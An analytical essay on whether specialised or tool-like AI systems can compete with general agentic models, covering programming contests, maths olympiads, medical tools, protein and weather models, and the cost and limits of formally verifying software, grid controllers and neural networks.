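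People may also stop improving the results much. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during the game. By the early 2000s, the humans had handed over most of the play and mainly chose among the program's suggested moves, though their choices still helped a great deal. From about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Users also often want a result more than advice about how to get it. For example, most people who ask for driving directions would be happy not to drive.

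The technical reason is that a system which can choose actions can also choose how to learn and think. It can pick the most informative data, spend more computation on hard questions, or look something up. Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always restrict itself to communicating, so it can do whatever the tool does and sometimes more. As Branwen admits, the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't show how big the agent's advantage is, and a company might reasonably give up a small gain to avoid a large risk.

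This part of the argument applies less well to language models, because they get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing actions. But Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, which OpenAI trained this way, could imitate agents. A developer who tries to build only a predictor may end up with something that behaves like an agent when a user asks it to.

Other writers reach the same conclusion with different arguments. A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, considers a tool that must find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. One of the most useful of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may well use the AI to carry it out. The owner can still reject the plan, so this argument is weaker than Branwen's. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues more simply that laboratories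 build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

Advocates of Tool AI have a reply, but it allows tools some autonomy. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, would rule out only systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Aguirre has little objection to an auction-bidding bot, because it is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. If a tool acts by itself, he wants a guarantee on the scope of its actions. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number.

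Aguirre argues that people already have nuclear physicists and need better tools for them, not an artificial physicist. He points out that many of the systems that outperform people, for instance at scientific prediction or games, are much narrower than chatbots. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still get the benefits of AGI later, once someone knows how to build it safely.

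That is a good argument about what humanity should do, but it doesn't remove the pressure Branwen describes. A company that leaves a human in the loop slows itself down, while the safety benefits go to everyone.

Branwen's argument is much less damaging to the other pathways, because it concerns what a system may do, not how much it knows. A trading program with no human overseer is fully an agent but extremely narrow, and Dalrymple's grid controller would be similar. Safeguarded AI lets a system act without a person approving each step if a proof or an automatic check covers the action. Under Amdahl's law, a check that takes milliseconds adds little delay, but a slow one would hold the system back as human approval does.

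### Programming contests

Researchers can more easily test whether specialised systems stay competitive, because they can give two systems the same problems. El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made one of the cleaner comparisons in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. They started with o1, OpenAI's first large reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. They then built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest with six programming problems and a maximum of 600 points.

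The specialisation had two parts. The team continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, and they designed a contest strategy by hand:

1. The system splits each problem into the subtasks that earn separate points and generates 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model writes 256 random test inputs, and the system groups together all programs that give the same outputs on every one.
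3. A scoring formula ranks the groups. The team tuned its weights on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. The system submits up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants have, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the same as the median contestant. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average, so the hand-built selection method added nearly 60 points.

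OpenAI then tried o3, a later reasoning model, on the same problems without the hand-built strategy. The model received each problem whole and made about 1,000 attempts at each, and the team submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. During training, o3 had learned some of the specialised system's techniques on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster, more complicated one.

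The team also measured the systems on simulated contests from Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, plus a filter that rejects programs failing the public tests | 2092 | – |
| o1-ioi, full contest strategy | 2214 | 213 |
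| o3, no hand-built strategy | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and three quarters of that gain came from a hand-built method for choosing which contest solutions to submit. o3 scored a further 510 points higher without that method. Its improvements also carried over to different work. An early version did 22.8% better than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where a better way of choosing contest submissions would not have helped.

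This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, though, because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 tested on the olympiad problems had more recent training data. It also doesn't show how o3 would have scored with the contest strategy added. It does show that a specialised model's lead over its own base model can disappear when the next base model arrives.

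Researchers soon returned to hand-built strategies, mostly around weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many solutions, clustered them by behaviour and submitted from the clusters in turn, much as o1-ioi had. Their model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, which they describe as a first for an open-weight model.

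*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained for several domains that also relied on a contest procedure. For each subtask, the model wrote 40 candidate programs per round for up to 50 rounds, seeing the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions each round. It scored 439.28 on the 2025 olympiad, again enough for gold, and solved 10 of the 12 problems from that year's university world finals. As recently as September 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) presented a full specialisation pipeline, from selecting problems to repeatedly correcting the model's answers, and tested it on the 2025 and 2026 olympiads.

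So specialising still helps in this domain. But these projects compare their systems mainly with a medal threshold, a fixed target, and all of them start from a general language model. They are good evidence that a team without the best general model can make up some of the difference, but poor evidence that a specialist would beat the best general model for long.

### The mathematics olympiad

A similar reversal happened in mathematics within a year. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems working together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 problems, one point short of gold.

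One of them was AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A version of Google's Gemini model translated around a million ordinary problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. Each proof that passed the checker was used to train it for harder problems. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved its geometry problem in 19 seconds. People had to translate the contest problems into formal language by hand, some solutions took up to three days, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

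In 2025 Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini in the International Mathematical Olympiad that read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it scored 35 within the contest's time limit. According to Willison (2025), an OpenAI model got the same score and solved the same five problems.

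The seven-point difference is worth one problem, and the two years had different problems, so the scores alone don't mean much. The bigger change is that nobody had to translate anything and the computing took hours instead of days. The Gemini model caught up with a system that DeepMind had designed around formal proof, but it was itself a specialised version of a general model. Luong and Lockhart say it had extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints about olympiad problems.

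The contest also gave no credit for proofs that a computer can check, which matter most to a narrow-first pathway. A computer can check AlphaProof's proofs, whereas the 2025 solutions needed expert graders. Needing experts is a minor inconvenience in a school contest, but for a power grid whose controller needs thousands of pages of proof, it could determine which system people can use. Specialised provers may therefore remain valuable where people need certainty, even if general models find more of the proofs. AlphaProof itself depended on a pre-trained language model and on Gemini's translations, so this would be a division of labour more than a success for narrow training.

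### Medicine

In medicine, whether specialised systems can do the valuable work depends on what "specialised" means. The term can describe a language model trained further on medical text, or a product built for doctors, with selected sources, references and a suitable layout.

The fine-tuned models have done badly. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) isolated the effect of specialisation well by comparing medical models with the models their developers had started from. Each model read a full biomedical article and answered multiple-choice questions that required critical judgement. Most pairs scored about the same, and in several the general model did better. Only one of the differences between general and medical models was statistically significant.

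*HIVMedQA* (2025) found much the same for questions about treating HIV, except that MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open Gemma model, often came second. The paper suggests that training on a narrow body of medical text can make a model lose some of the broad language ability it needs for ambiguous cases.

Size seems to matter more. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, clearly ahead of every medical model. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper takes this as evidence that tuning works well for small models. The evidence is weak, because with scores this low, the similarity may only show that both models are unsuitable.

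Products for doctors look more competitive, but two studies from mid-2026 reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes one, in which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, compared three general models with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of three AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions. For another 100 questions, based on real queries from physicians, three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it. The general models did better on all of these measures. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, claiming that the general models had seen the benchmark answers in training and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann stands by the study and says that the team made the required disclosures.

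*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working within their own specialties, 149 physicians judged pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

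Even with a win difference of this size, many comparisons can be ties. Against GPT-5.5, for instance, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40%. Length also affected the ratings. Every system had a positive accuracy score when it gave the longer answer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer 83.4% of the time.

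OpenEvidence conducted the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and paid those who did. The researchers weren't affiliated with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and released the data, which makes deliberate bias less likely but doesn't address the low response rate.

Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and note that the NYU questions came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. In both studies, the kind of tool that had supplied the questions did better, which may be because doctors already send each tool the questions it handles well. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14.1 points. The NYU team had also used HealthBench and found the reverse, with different graders and earlier general models, so part of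 the disagreement remains unexplained.

On this evidence, extra training on medical text gives a model little lasting advantage, but building a good product around the model might give it a real advantage. Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" and say that better prompts might improve the general models. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

### Where specialised systems lead

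The best cases for specialisation are outside language processing. In CASP, a regular blind test of protein-structure prediction, organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not published. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

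Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather forecasting model it published in 2023, on about four decades of weather records. GraphCast produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip, and it beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 test measures. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities.

AlphaFold has been compared with other structure predictors, GraphCast with a physics simulation, and Waymo with human drivers. None of these comparisons involved a chatbot, so the view that specialised systems still lead in 2026 rests partly on the nature of the tasks. A good general model for images, motion and measurements could change that view.

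The tasks currently share some features that favour specialised systems. Their data consist of atomic coordinates, grids of air pressure or signals from cameras and radar, and a model can learn only a limited amount about these from text. In forecasting, feedback is easy to get, because the next day's weather shows how good the forecast was. Speed and cost matter too. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a model that reasons for two seconds before braking is too slow to be useful, even if it reaches the right decision.

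General models caught up with specialised systems in contest programming and formal proof, where feedback is easy to get, so easy feedback alone can't protect a specialised system's lead. Problems in both domains come as text, and the developer of a general model can train it on the same automatic scores. Unusual data and tight time limits probably protect a specialised system better.

General models can also be useful in these systems' domains without replacing them. A chatbot with access to AlphaFold can run it for a biologist and explain the result. This improves coverage, because more people can use the narrow system, but a general model then controls when that system is used.

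### The bitter lesson

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), as a reason to expect general AI to beat specialised systems everywhere. Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. He argues from the history of AI that building researchers' knowledge of a domain into a system helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from an approach that uses far more computation for search or learning. The underlying reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it improve every year.

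In Sutton's lesson, "general" describes methods rather than systems. His examples include the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, and Go programs that learned by playing against themselves. Each could play only one game, and they won because their designers had stopped trying to write down what good players know. The lesson therefore counts against hand-built expertise, but neither for nor against specialisation.

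The programming contests fit this reading well. OpenAI's hand-built strategy helped o1-ioi straight away, but a later model with more reinforcement learning did better without it. AlphaFold 2 fits less neatly, because its designers built in some knowledge of how proteins evolve and fold. But it also learned from a large public collection of measured structures, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped some of the specialised components.

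The lesson does favour generality when a domain can't supply enough training material. A Go program can create unlimited practice games, and AlphaProof could practise on a million formal problems because a proof checker could verify its answers. It is much harder to generate a million realistic medical consultations and judge each one reliably. A developer with ample computing power but limited medical data has to use most of that power to train on other subjects, which produces a general model. This may be why extra medical training added so little to general models.

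Breadth also has a business advantage that Sutton doesn't discuss. The developer of a general model can spread its cost over every industry that uses it, while the developer of a specialised model has to recover the cost from one.

### Which tasks suit narrow systems

| Kind of task | Can a narrow system cover it? | Does a specialised system stay competitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a well-measured physical system, such as the weather or a protein's shape | Yes | Yes, so far |
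| Controlling a machine under tight time limits, such as a car | Mostly | Yes, while general models are too slow or expensive |
| Solving text problems that a computer can mark, such as contest programming | Yes | Usually not for long, unless users need a formal proof |
| Answering experts' questions in one field, such as medicine | Partly | Disputed; the product around the model matters more than extra training |
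| Doing a whole job that mixes many tasks, such as handling insurance claims | No | No, once general models are reliable enough |

The assumption holds best in the top two rows and fails in the bottom one. A single profession can include both kinds of work, as medicine does. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

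A forecaster who defines "narrow" by output or authority can be more optimistic, because a restricted general model then counts as a narrow system and already has a general model's skills. But it still has to compete with the unrestricted version of the same model. The restrictions may barely reduce its usefulness for driving or grid control, which don't require unrelated abilities such as writing letters. For the claims handler's job, they would remove much of what makes a general model worth paying for.

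## Whether the needed properties can be verified

A mistake in driving or grid control can kill people, so the pathway requires showing, in a way outsiders can check, that the systems doing these jobs are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues divide a safety guarantee into a world model, a specification and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. Any of the three can fail even if the other two are sound.

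### A guarantee for a power grid

Suppose a controller commands a set of large batteries on a European power grid, and its specification is that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The grid's generators turn in step, so the current normally alternates at 50 hertz, or 50 times a second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops too far, equipment disconnects automatically to avoid damage, which can start a blackout.

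A very simple world model gives the speed of the drop, in hertz per second, as

50 × d / (2H)

where d is the shortfall in supply as a fraction of the grid's capacity, and H, in seconds, measures how much energy the spinning generators store. Suppose H is 4, the largest power station provides 5% of capacity, and the batteries can replace all of its output after one second. If the station fails, the frequency falls by 0.31 hertz to about 49.7, and the specification holds. A few years later, solar panels, which have no spinning parts, have replaced half the generators, and H is 2. The same failure now takes the frequency down to about 49.4. The proof contains no mistake, but it describes a grid that no longer exists.

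The specification can fail even if the world model is accurate. It doesn't include any requirements about customers, so a controller could meet it by cutting off a hospital whenever demand rose. Forbidding all disconnections would be too strict, because cutting off one district is sometimes the only way to save the rest. Engineers can write a compromise into the specification, but someone first has to decide whose power matters most, which can't be settled by a proof.

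The verifier might accept a false proof, but this is fairly unlikely because a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. More often, the verifier finds no proof, even when the controller is safe. The grid operator then has to choose between using a controller without a guarantee and using no controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Applied to the grid, the scales look roughly like this:

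| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Equations that grid engineers have audited | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | An instruction in ordinary language, which another AI interprets | Hand-written limits on a few measurable quantities, such as frequency | A complete statement of what people want from the grid |
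| Verifier | A collection of tests | An automated search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |

A single guarantee can mix these levels. Engineers might describe the batteries with precise equations and the customers much more loosely.

### What two proofs cost

The best evidence on how much work verification takes comes from ordinary software, where the world model is mostly a description of a programming language and a processor. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code meets its specification in every case, which rules out crashes, infinite loops and several common types of security hole. People using the kernel had found 16 defects in it before the developers began the proof of the C code in earnest,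 and the proof exposed another 144.

seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code but not the assembly or start-up code.

Published figures for the size of the proof differ because they count different things. Trustworthy Systems gives 200,000 lines of proof and about 25 person-years for the entire project, including design and documentation. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) excludes automatically generated proofs and work on reusable libraries, which leaves 165,000 lines and 11 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives 480,000 lines, perhaps because the team had by then proved further security properties. On the lowest count, each verified line of C took 22 lines of proof and, at 1,800 working hours a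 year, about 2.6 hours of work.

A system a hundred times larger would have 750,000 lines of code, which is still modest for commercial software. If the effort grew in proportion, the proof would take 1,100 person-years and cost $220 million at $200,000 per person-year. A government or large company could afford that for something important. Finding the staff might be harder. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods in 2006.

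But the effort probably grows faster than the code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* reports a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof, across 15,018 lemmas. If whole systems follow the same pattern and the specification grows in proportion to the code, a system a hundred times larger would need 10,000 times as much proof, or 110,000 person-years of work. This is a long extrapolation from individual lemmas, but it makes sense intuitively because each new feature can disturb properties that the rest of the system relies on, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features.

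Dividing the system into modules would help. If the cost is proportional to the square of the specification's size S, then k equal, independent modules cost

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Dividing the code into a hundred modules would bring the 110,000 person-years back down to 1,100, plus the work of proving that the modules together meet the overall specification. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* presents this calculation as a deliberate oversimplification. According to the paper, seL4 itself probably could not be divided this way, since nearly everything in a microkernel interacts with everything else.

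The CompCert compiler shows how much effort a modular design can save. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and CompCert's developers proved that the machine code behaves as the original program does. This specification is fairly simple, and the compiler is divided into more than ten passes, each with its own proof. The code and proof together took 42,000 lines and three person-years. About 14% of those lines are the compiler itself, so each line of the compiler took a little under an hour to write and verify. Verifying seL4 took nearly three times as long per line of code, not counting the programming.

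Verified software doesn't have to be slow. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 kernel takes 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 for a competing unverified kernel. They also report that code compiled with CompCert runs about 12% slower than code from a standard compiler at a common optimisation setting. CompCert now supports almost all of the 2011 C standard on four families of processors.

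CompCert has also had an unusually thorough independent test. In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported that a tool which generates random programs had found 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its description of the hardware. The tool found none in CompCert's verified middle section, but found some in the middle section of every other compiler tested. The seL4 project also still runs tests, partly to check code whose correctness its proof assumes.

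A developer who changes verified software must also produce a new proof. When the seL4 team added interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces, redoing the proof took one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the effort they had already put into it. Engineers who want to retrain a grid controller every month would need proofs that take far less work.

### Red-team trials on aircraft

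The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether software built with formal methods could keep attackers out of real vehicles. Its test aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. At each stage, a red team of professional penetration testers had six weeks to break in, with access to the source code and design documents.

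At the start, the red team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls. Researchers then spent 16 months replacing the quadcopter's software, after which the red team failed to break in. The new software had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, more than ten times as many as seL4's developers had verified, but the researchers proved much less about this code. They wrote much of it in a new language that prevents memory errors, and they proved that the aircraft would discard any message that wasn't authenticated and correctly formed.

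In the next, harder trial, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for verified code that communicated with the ground and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. The researchers gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux partition. During a flight, the red team destroyed the camera application but couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing configured the helicopter similarly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

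In the last phase, researchers added a geofence, a small program that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. Neither malware from a dishonest maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave it.

This is one of the most encouraging results for a narrow-first pathway, because nobody has to understand the software inside the fence. An inscrutable neural network could replace the camera application. The fence only keeps the aircraft in a certain area, though, and doesn't show that the aircraft will fly well there.

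The trials also excluded physical access and hardware attacks, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips. Six weeks without a break-in is also only a test result, although the test was demanding.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a program such as seL4 can follow the program's design. A neural network consists of layers of arithmetic whose numbers come from training, but it is still a mathematical function, so a verifier can try to prove a property of its output for a whole range of inputs.

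Suppose the grid controller contains a network with two neurons. The network's input x is the deviation in frequency, scaled to run from −1 to 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network outputs their sum, which sets how much power the batteries exchange with the grid. Engineers want a proof that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

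Bound propagation carries ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. In its simplest form, it finds that each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation ignores the fact that both neurons can't be active at once, so it fails to prove the limit. Verifiers have two main remedies:

- Branch and bound divides the inputs into cases. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the total is at most 1. The same reasoning works for the other half, and the two cases together prove the limit.
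- Linear bounds keep x in the calculation. The first neuron never outputs more than (1 + x)/2 and the second never more than (1 − x)/2. These add up to exactly 1 for every x, so there is no need to divide anything.

Leading verifiers combine both methods. In the worst case, each neuron that might be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good linear bounds can eliminate most of these early.

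A standard early example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Researchers have proved, for instance, that one network advises a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, has since used much larger networks. Its problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and networks that plan the output of power stations on standard test grids.

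As the networks get larger, though, the verified properties usually get narrower. For an image classifier, the typical property is that a tiny change to the pixels of one picture won't change the label. This doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover other pictures. Frontier language models are probably thousands of times larger than VGG-16.

A controller also acts repeatedly, so a series of steps that each look safe could still end in a blackout. Barrier certificates, described earlier, cover the whole run. Suppose x is now the deviation in hertz, and each second the controller halves it before a disturbance of at most 0.2 hertz arrives. Let B(x) = |x| − 0.5. Whenever B is zero or less, the next deviation is at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 hertz, so B stays below zero. If the grid starts within its limits, it never leaves them. Here B can safely rise from one second to the next,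 as long as it never exceeds zero.

For a complicated grid, developers can train a second neural network to act as B. A verifier then looks for states in which B breaks the rules, and the developers add those states to the training data and retrain B. This takes much more computation as the number of measurements grows. Checking just 10 of them in steps of 1% of their range would mean 10²⁰ combinations, so a verifier needs good bounds to rule out large regions at once. It may often take less work to leave the controlling network unverified and prove the correctness of a small program that overrides it, as HACMS did with its geofence.

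### How much of the work AI can do

If proofs take hours per line, AI could help a lot by writing them. Researchers have mostly tested this in the programming languages Dafny, Verus (which works with Rust) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies hints and an automatic solver fills in the rest, while in Lean the author usually has to write out many more of the steps.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave general models a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof. The models had five attempts on most tasks and received the checker's error messages after each failure. *AlgoVeri* used the same 77 classical algorithms and specifications in each of three languages, which makes the languages easier to compare.

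| Benchmark | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, thousands of mostly short tasks | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| *AlgoVeri*, 77 classical algorithms | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

Scores in Lean are low partly because its proofs can be tedious. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) describes a program that adds 3 to one entry of a list, sets another entry to 516 and leaves the others alone. The Lean proof that the program does this is long, and Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't find it, but a solver like the one behind Dafny can easily prove the same thing.

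Progress has been fast on DafnyBench, an older benchmark that gives the model an existing program and asks it to restore missing hints. The best score at its release was about 68%, and Bursuc and colleagues reported 96% about a year later. But according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% includes every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model solved about 89%. The first row of the table may pool models in the same way, in which case no single model reached the score shown there.

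Short, separate tasks leave out most of what made seL4 laborious to verify, such as properties that hold across an entire system. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) therefore collected 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust projects, including operating systems and storage systems. *KVerus* (2026) presents a tool that searches a project for relevant definitions and existing lemmas before it prompts a model for a proof. The tool succeeded on 51.0% of tasks from complete code repositories.

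The tool also wrote 1,387 lines of proof for CortenMM, the memory-management part of an operating system called Asterinas. These lines verified 23 functions and made up 21% of the project's proof code. This is useful work on real software, but the 1,387 lines are less than 1% of the length of the seL4 proof. That comparison overstates the gap a little, since proofs in Verus tend to be shorter.

AI has also produced verified software by a less direct route. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system that translates the written standards for network data formats into a small formal language. A verified compiler then generates a parser, the program that checks and reads incoming data. This method has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

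If AI could write half of the proofs for the 750,000-line system without human effort, and the other half were equally hard, the effort would fall from 1,100 to 550 person-years. The remaining proofs would probably be harder than average, so the saving would be smaller. To verify the larger system with only as much human effort as seL4 took, AI would have to do 99% of the work. The scores above are no evidence that it can. But they all predate GPT-6 Astra, and the best single model's score on DafnyBench rose by about 21 points in a year, so much larger savings are plausible within a few years.

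### Saying what the system should do

If proofs become easy to produce, the main difficulty will be specifying what the program should do. Lahiri illustrates this with the request "remove duplicates". Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4 and others 1, 3, 4. A proof can show that a program does one of these, but only the user knows which one they intended.

Errors in specifications can also be hard to see. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no element repeated in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. It should also have required the result to include every element that appears in both lists. The grid specification has much the same flaw, because it limits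 the frequency but doesn't require the controller to keep anyone supplied with power.

Researchers have several partial remedies. One method that Lahiri describes tests a specification on examples, to see whether it accepts correct results and rejects deliberately altered ones. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, look for parts of a program that could change arbitrarily without making the proof fail, a sign that the specification doesn't constrain them. A tool can also ask users to approve or reject sample results. In a study of 15 professional developers, one such tool raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

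All of these remedies except the search for unconstrained code need someone who can judge whether a particular result is right. This is easy for two short lists. Grid operators could probably do it for simulated storms, though they might disagree about which district to cut off first. For an AI tutor, people disagree about what a good result is, and they may not know for years whether a pupil got one.

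### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies only to a model, and that models of people, biology and open environments aren't good enough for proofs about them to mean much. The successes described so far don't answer this objection. Unlike the human body, the C language and the processors that run it were designed by engineers, who published documents describing how both behave.

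Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. A better theorem prover doesn't speed up those measurements.

They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This keeps the guarantee from overstating safety but may also make it useless. If there is a 5% chance that a model of a drug's effects is wrong in some unknown way, no proof from that model can bring the guaranteed risk of harm below 5%, whereas the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification was 0.01%.

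They also argue that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan only has to work once and whoever is behind it can try again after a failure, while a safety proof must cover everything that could go wrong. For example, someone might find a harmful virus by trial and error without a model that could have predicted its effects.

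Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a proof to a set of tests with hidden assumptions, but it doesn't show that either is strong enough.

The practical replies are stronger because they reduce how much anyone has to model. Developers can choose a bounded, well-understood domain, as Dalrymple does with the grid. Where people are involved, the model can allow every behaviour within some set instead of predicting which one will occur. For example, if the grid controller's model allowed demand to change suddenly by any amount up to 5% of capacity, and the proof covered every case, the model wouldn't need to represent human psychology.

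Such a conservative model makes safety requirements harder to meet. Suppose the engineers also allow for H being as low as 2. A 5% shortfall would then lower the frequency by the permitted half hertz in 0.8 seconds, so the grid would need batteries that respond within that time instead of within one second. That may be affordable. But a driverless car would have to crawl along a city street if its model assumed that any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment.

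Developers can also monitor the assumptions while the system runs, as in Dalrymple's workflow. A grid operator could measure H continuously and start spare generators before it fell below the value in the proof. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup system with a smaller specification, perhaps only that the car stops safely.

Monitoring works only if there is time to react and a safe state to return to. A car can usually pull over, for example, but a doctor can't take back a drug once the patient has swallowed it. Monitoring is also limited to the assumptions that someone thought to write down.

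### Software, machines and living things

Verification is most advanced in software, and the effort it requires largely determines how far it can spread. Fisher and colleagues advise developers to verify only the parts everything else depends on, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography, and to write the code and its proof together. Weaker properties take much less work to verify. Facebook's Infer tool could check the company's complete Android and iOS code in four hours, but it ruled out only two common kinds of error. Large-scale use of verified software is therefore a realistic forecast if verifying a few useful properties is enough. Full correctness for large systems is much less likely in the next few years, unless AI takes over nearly all of the proof work.

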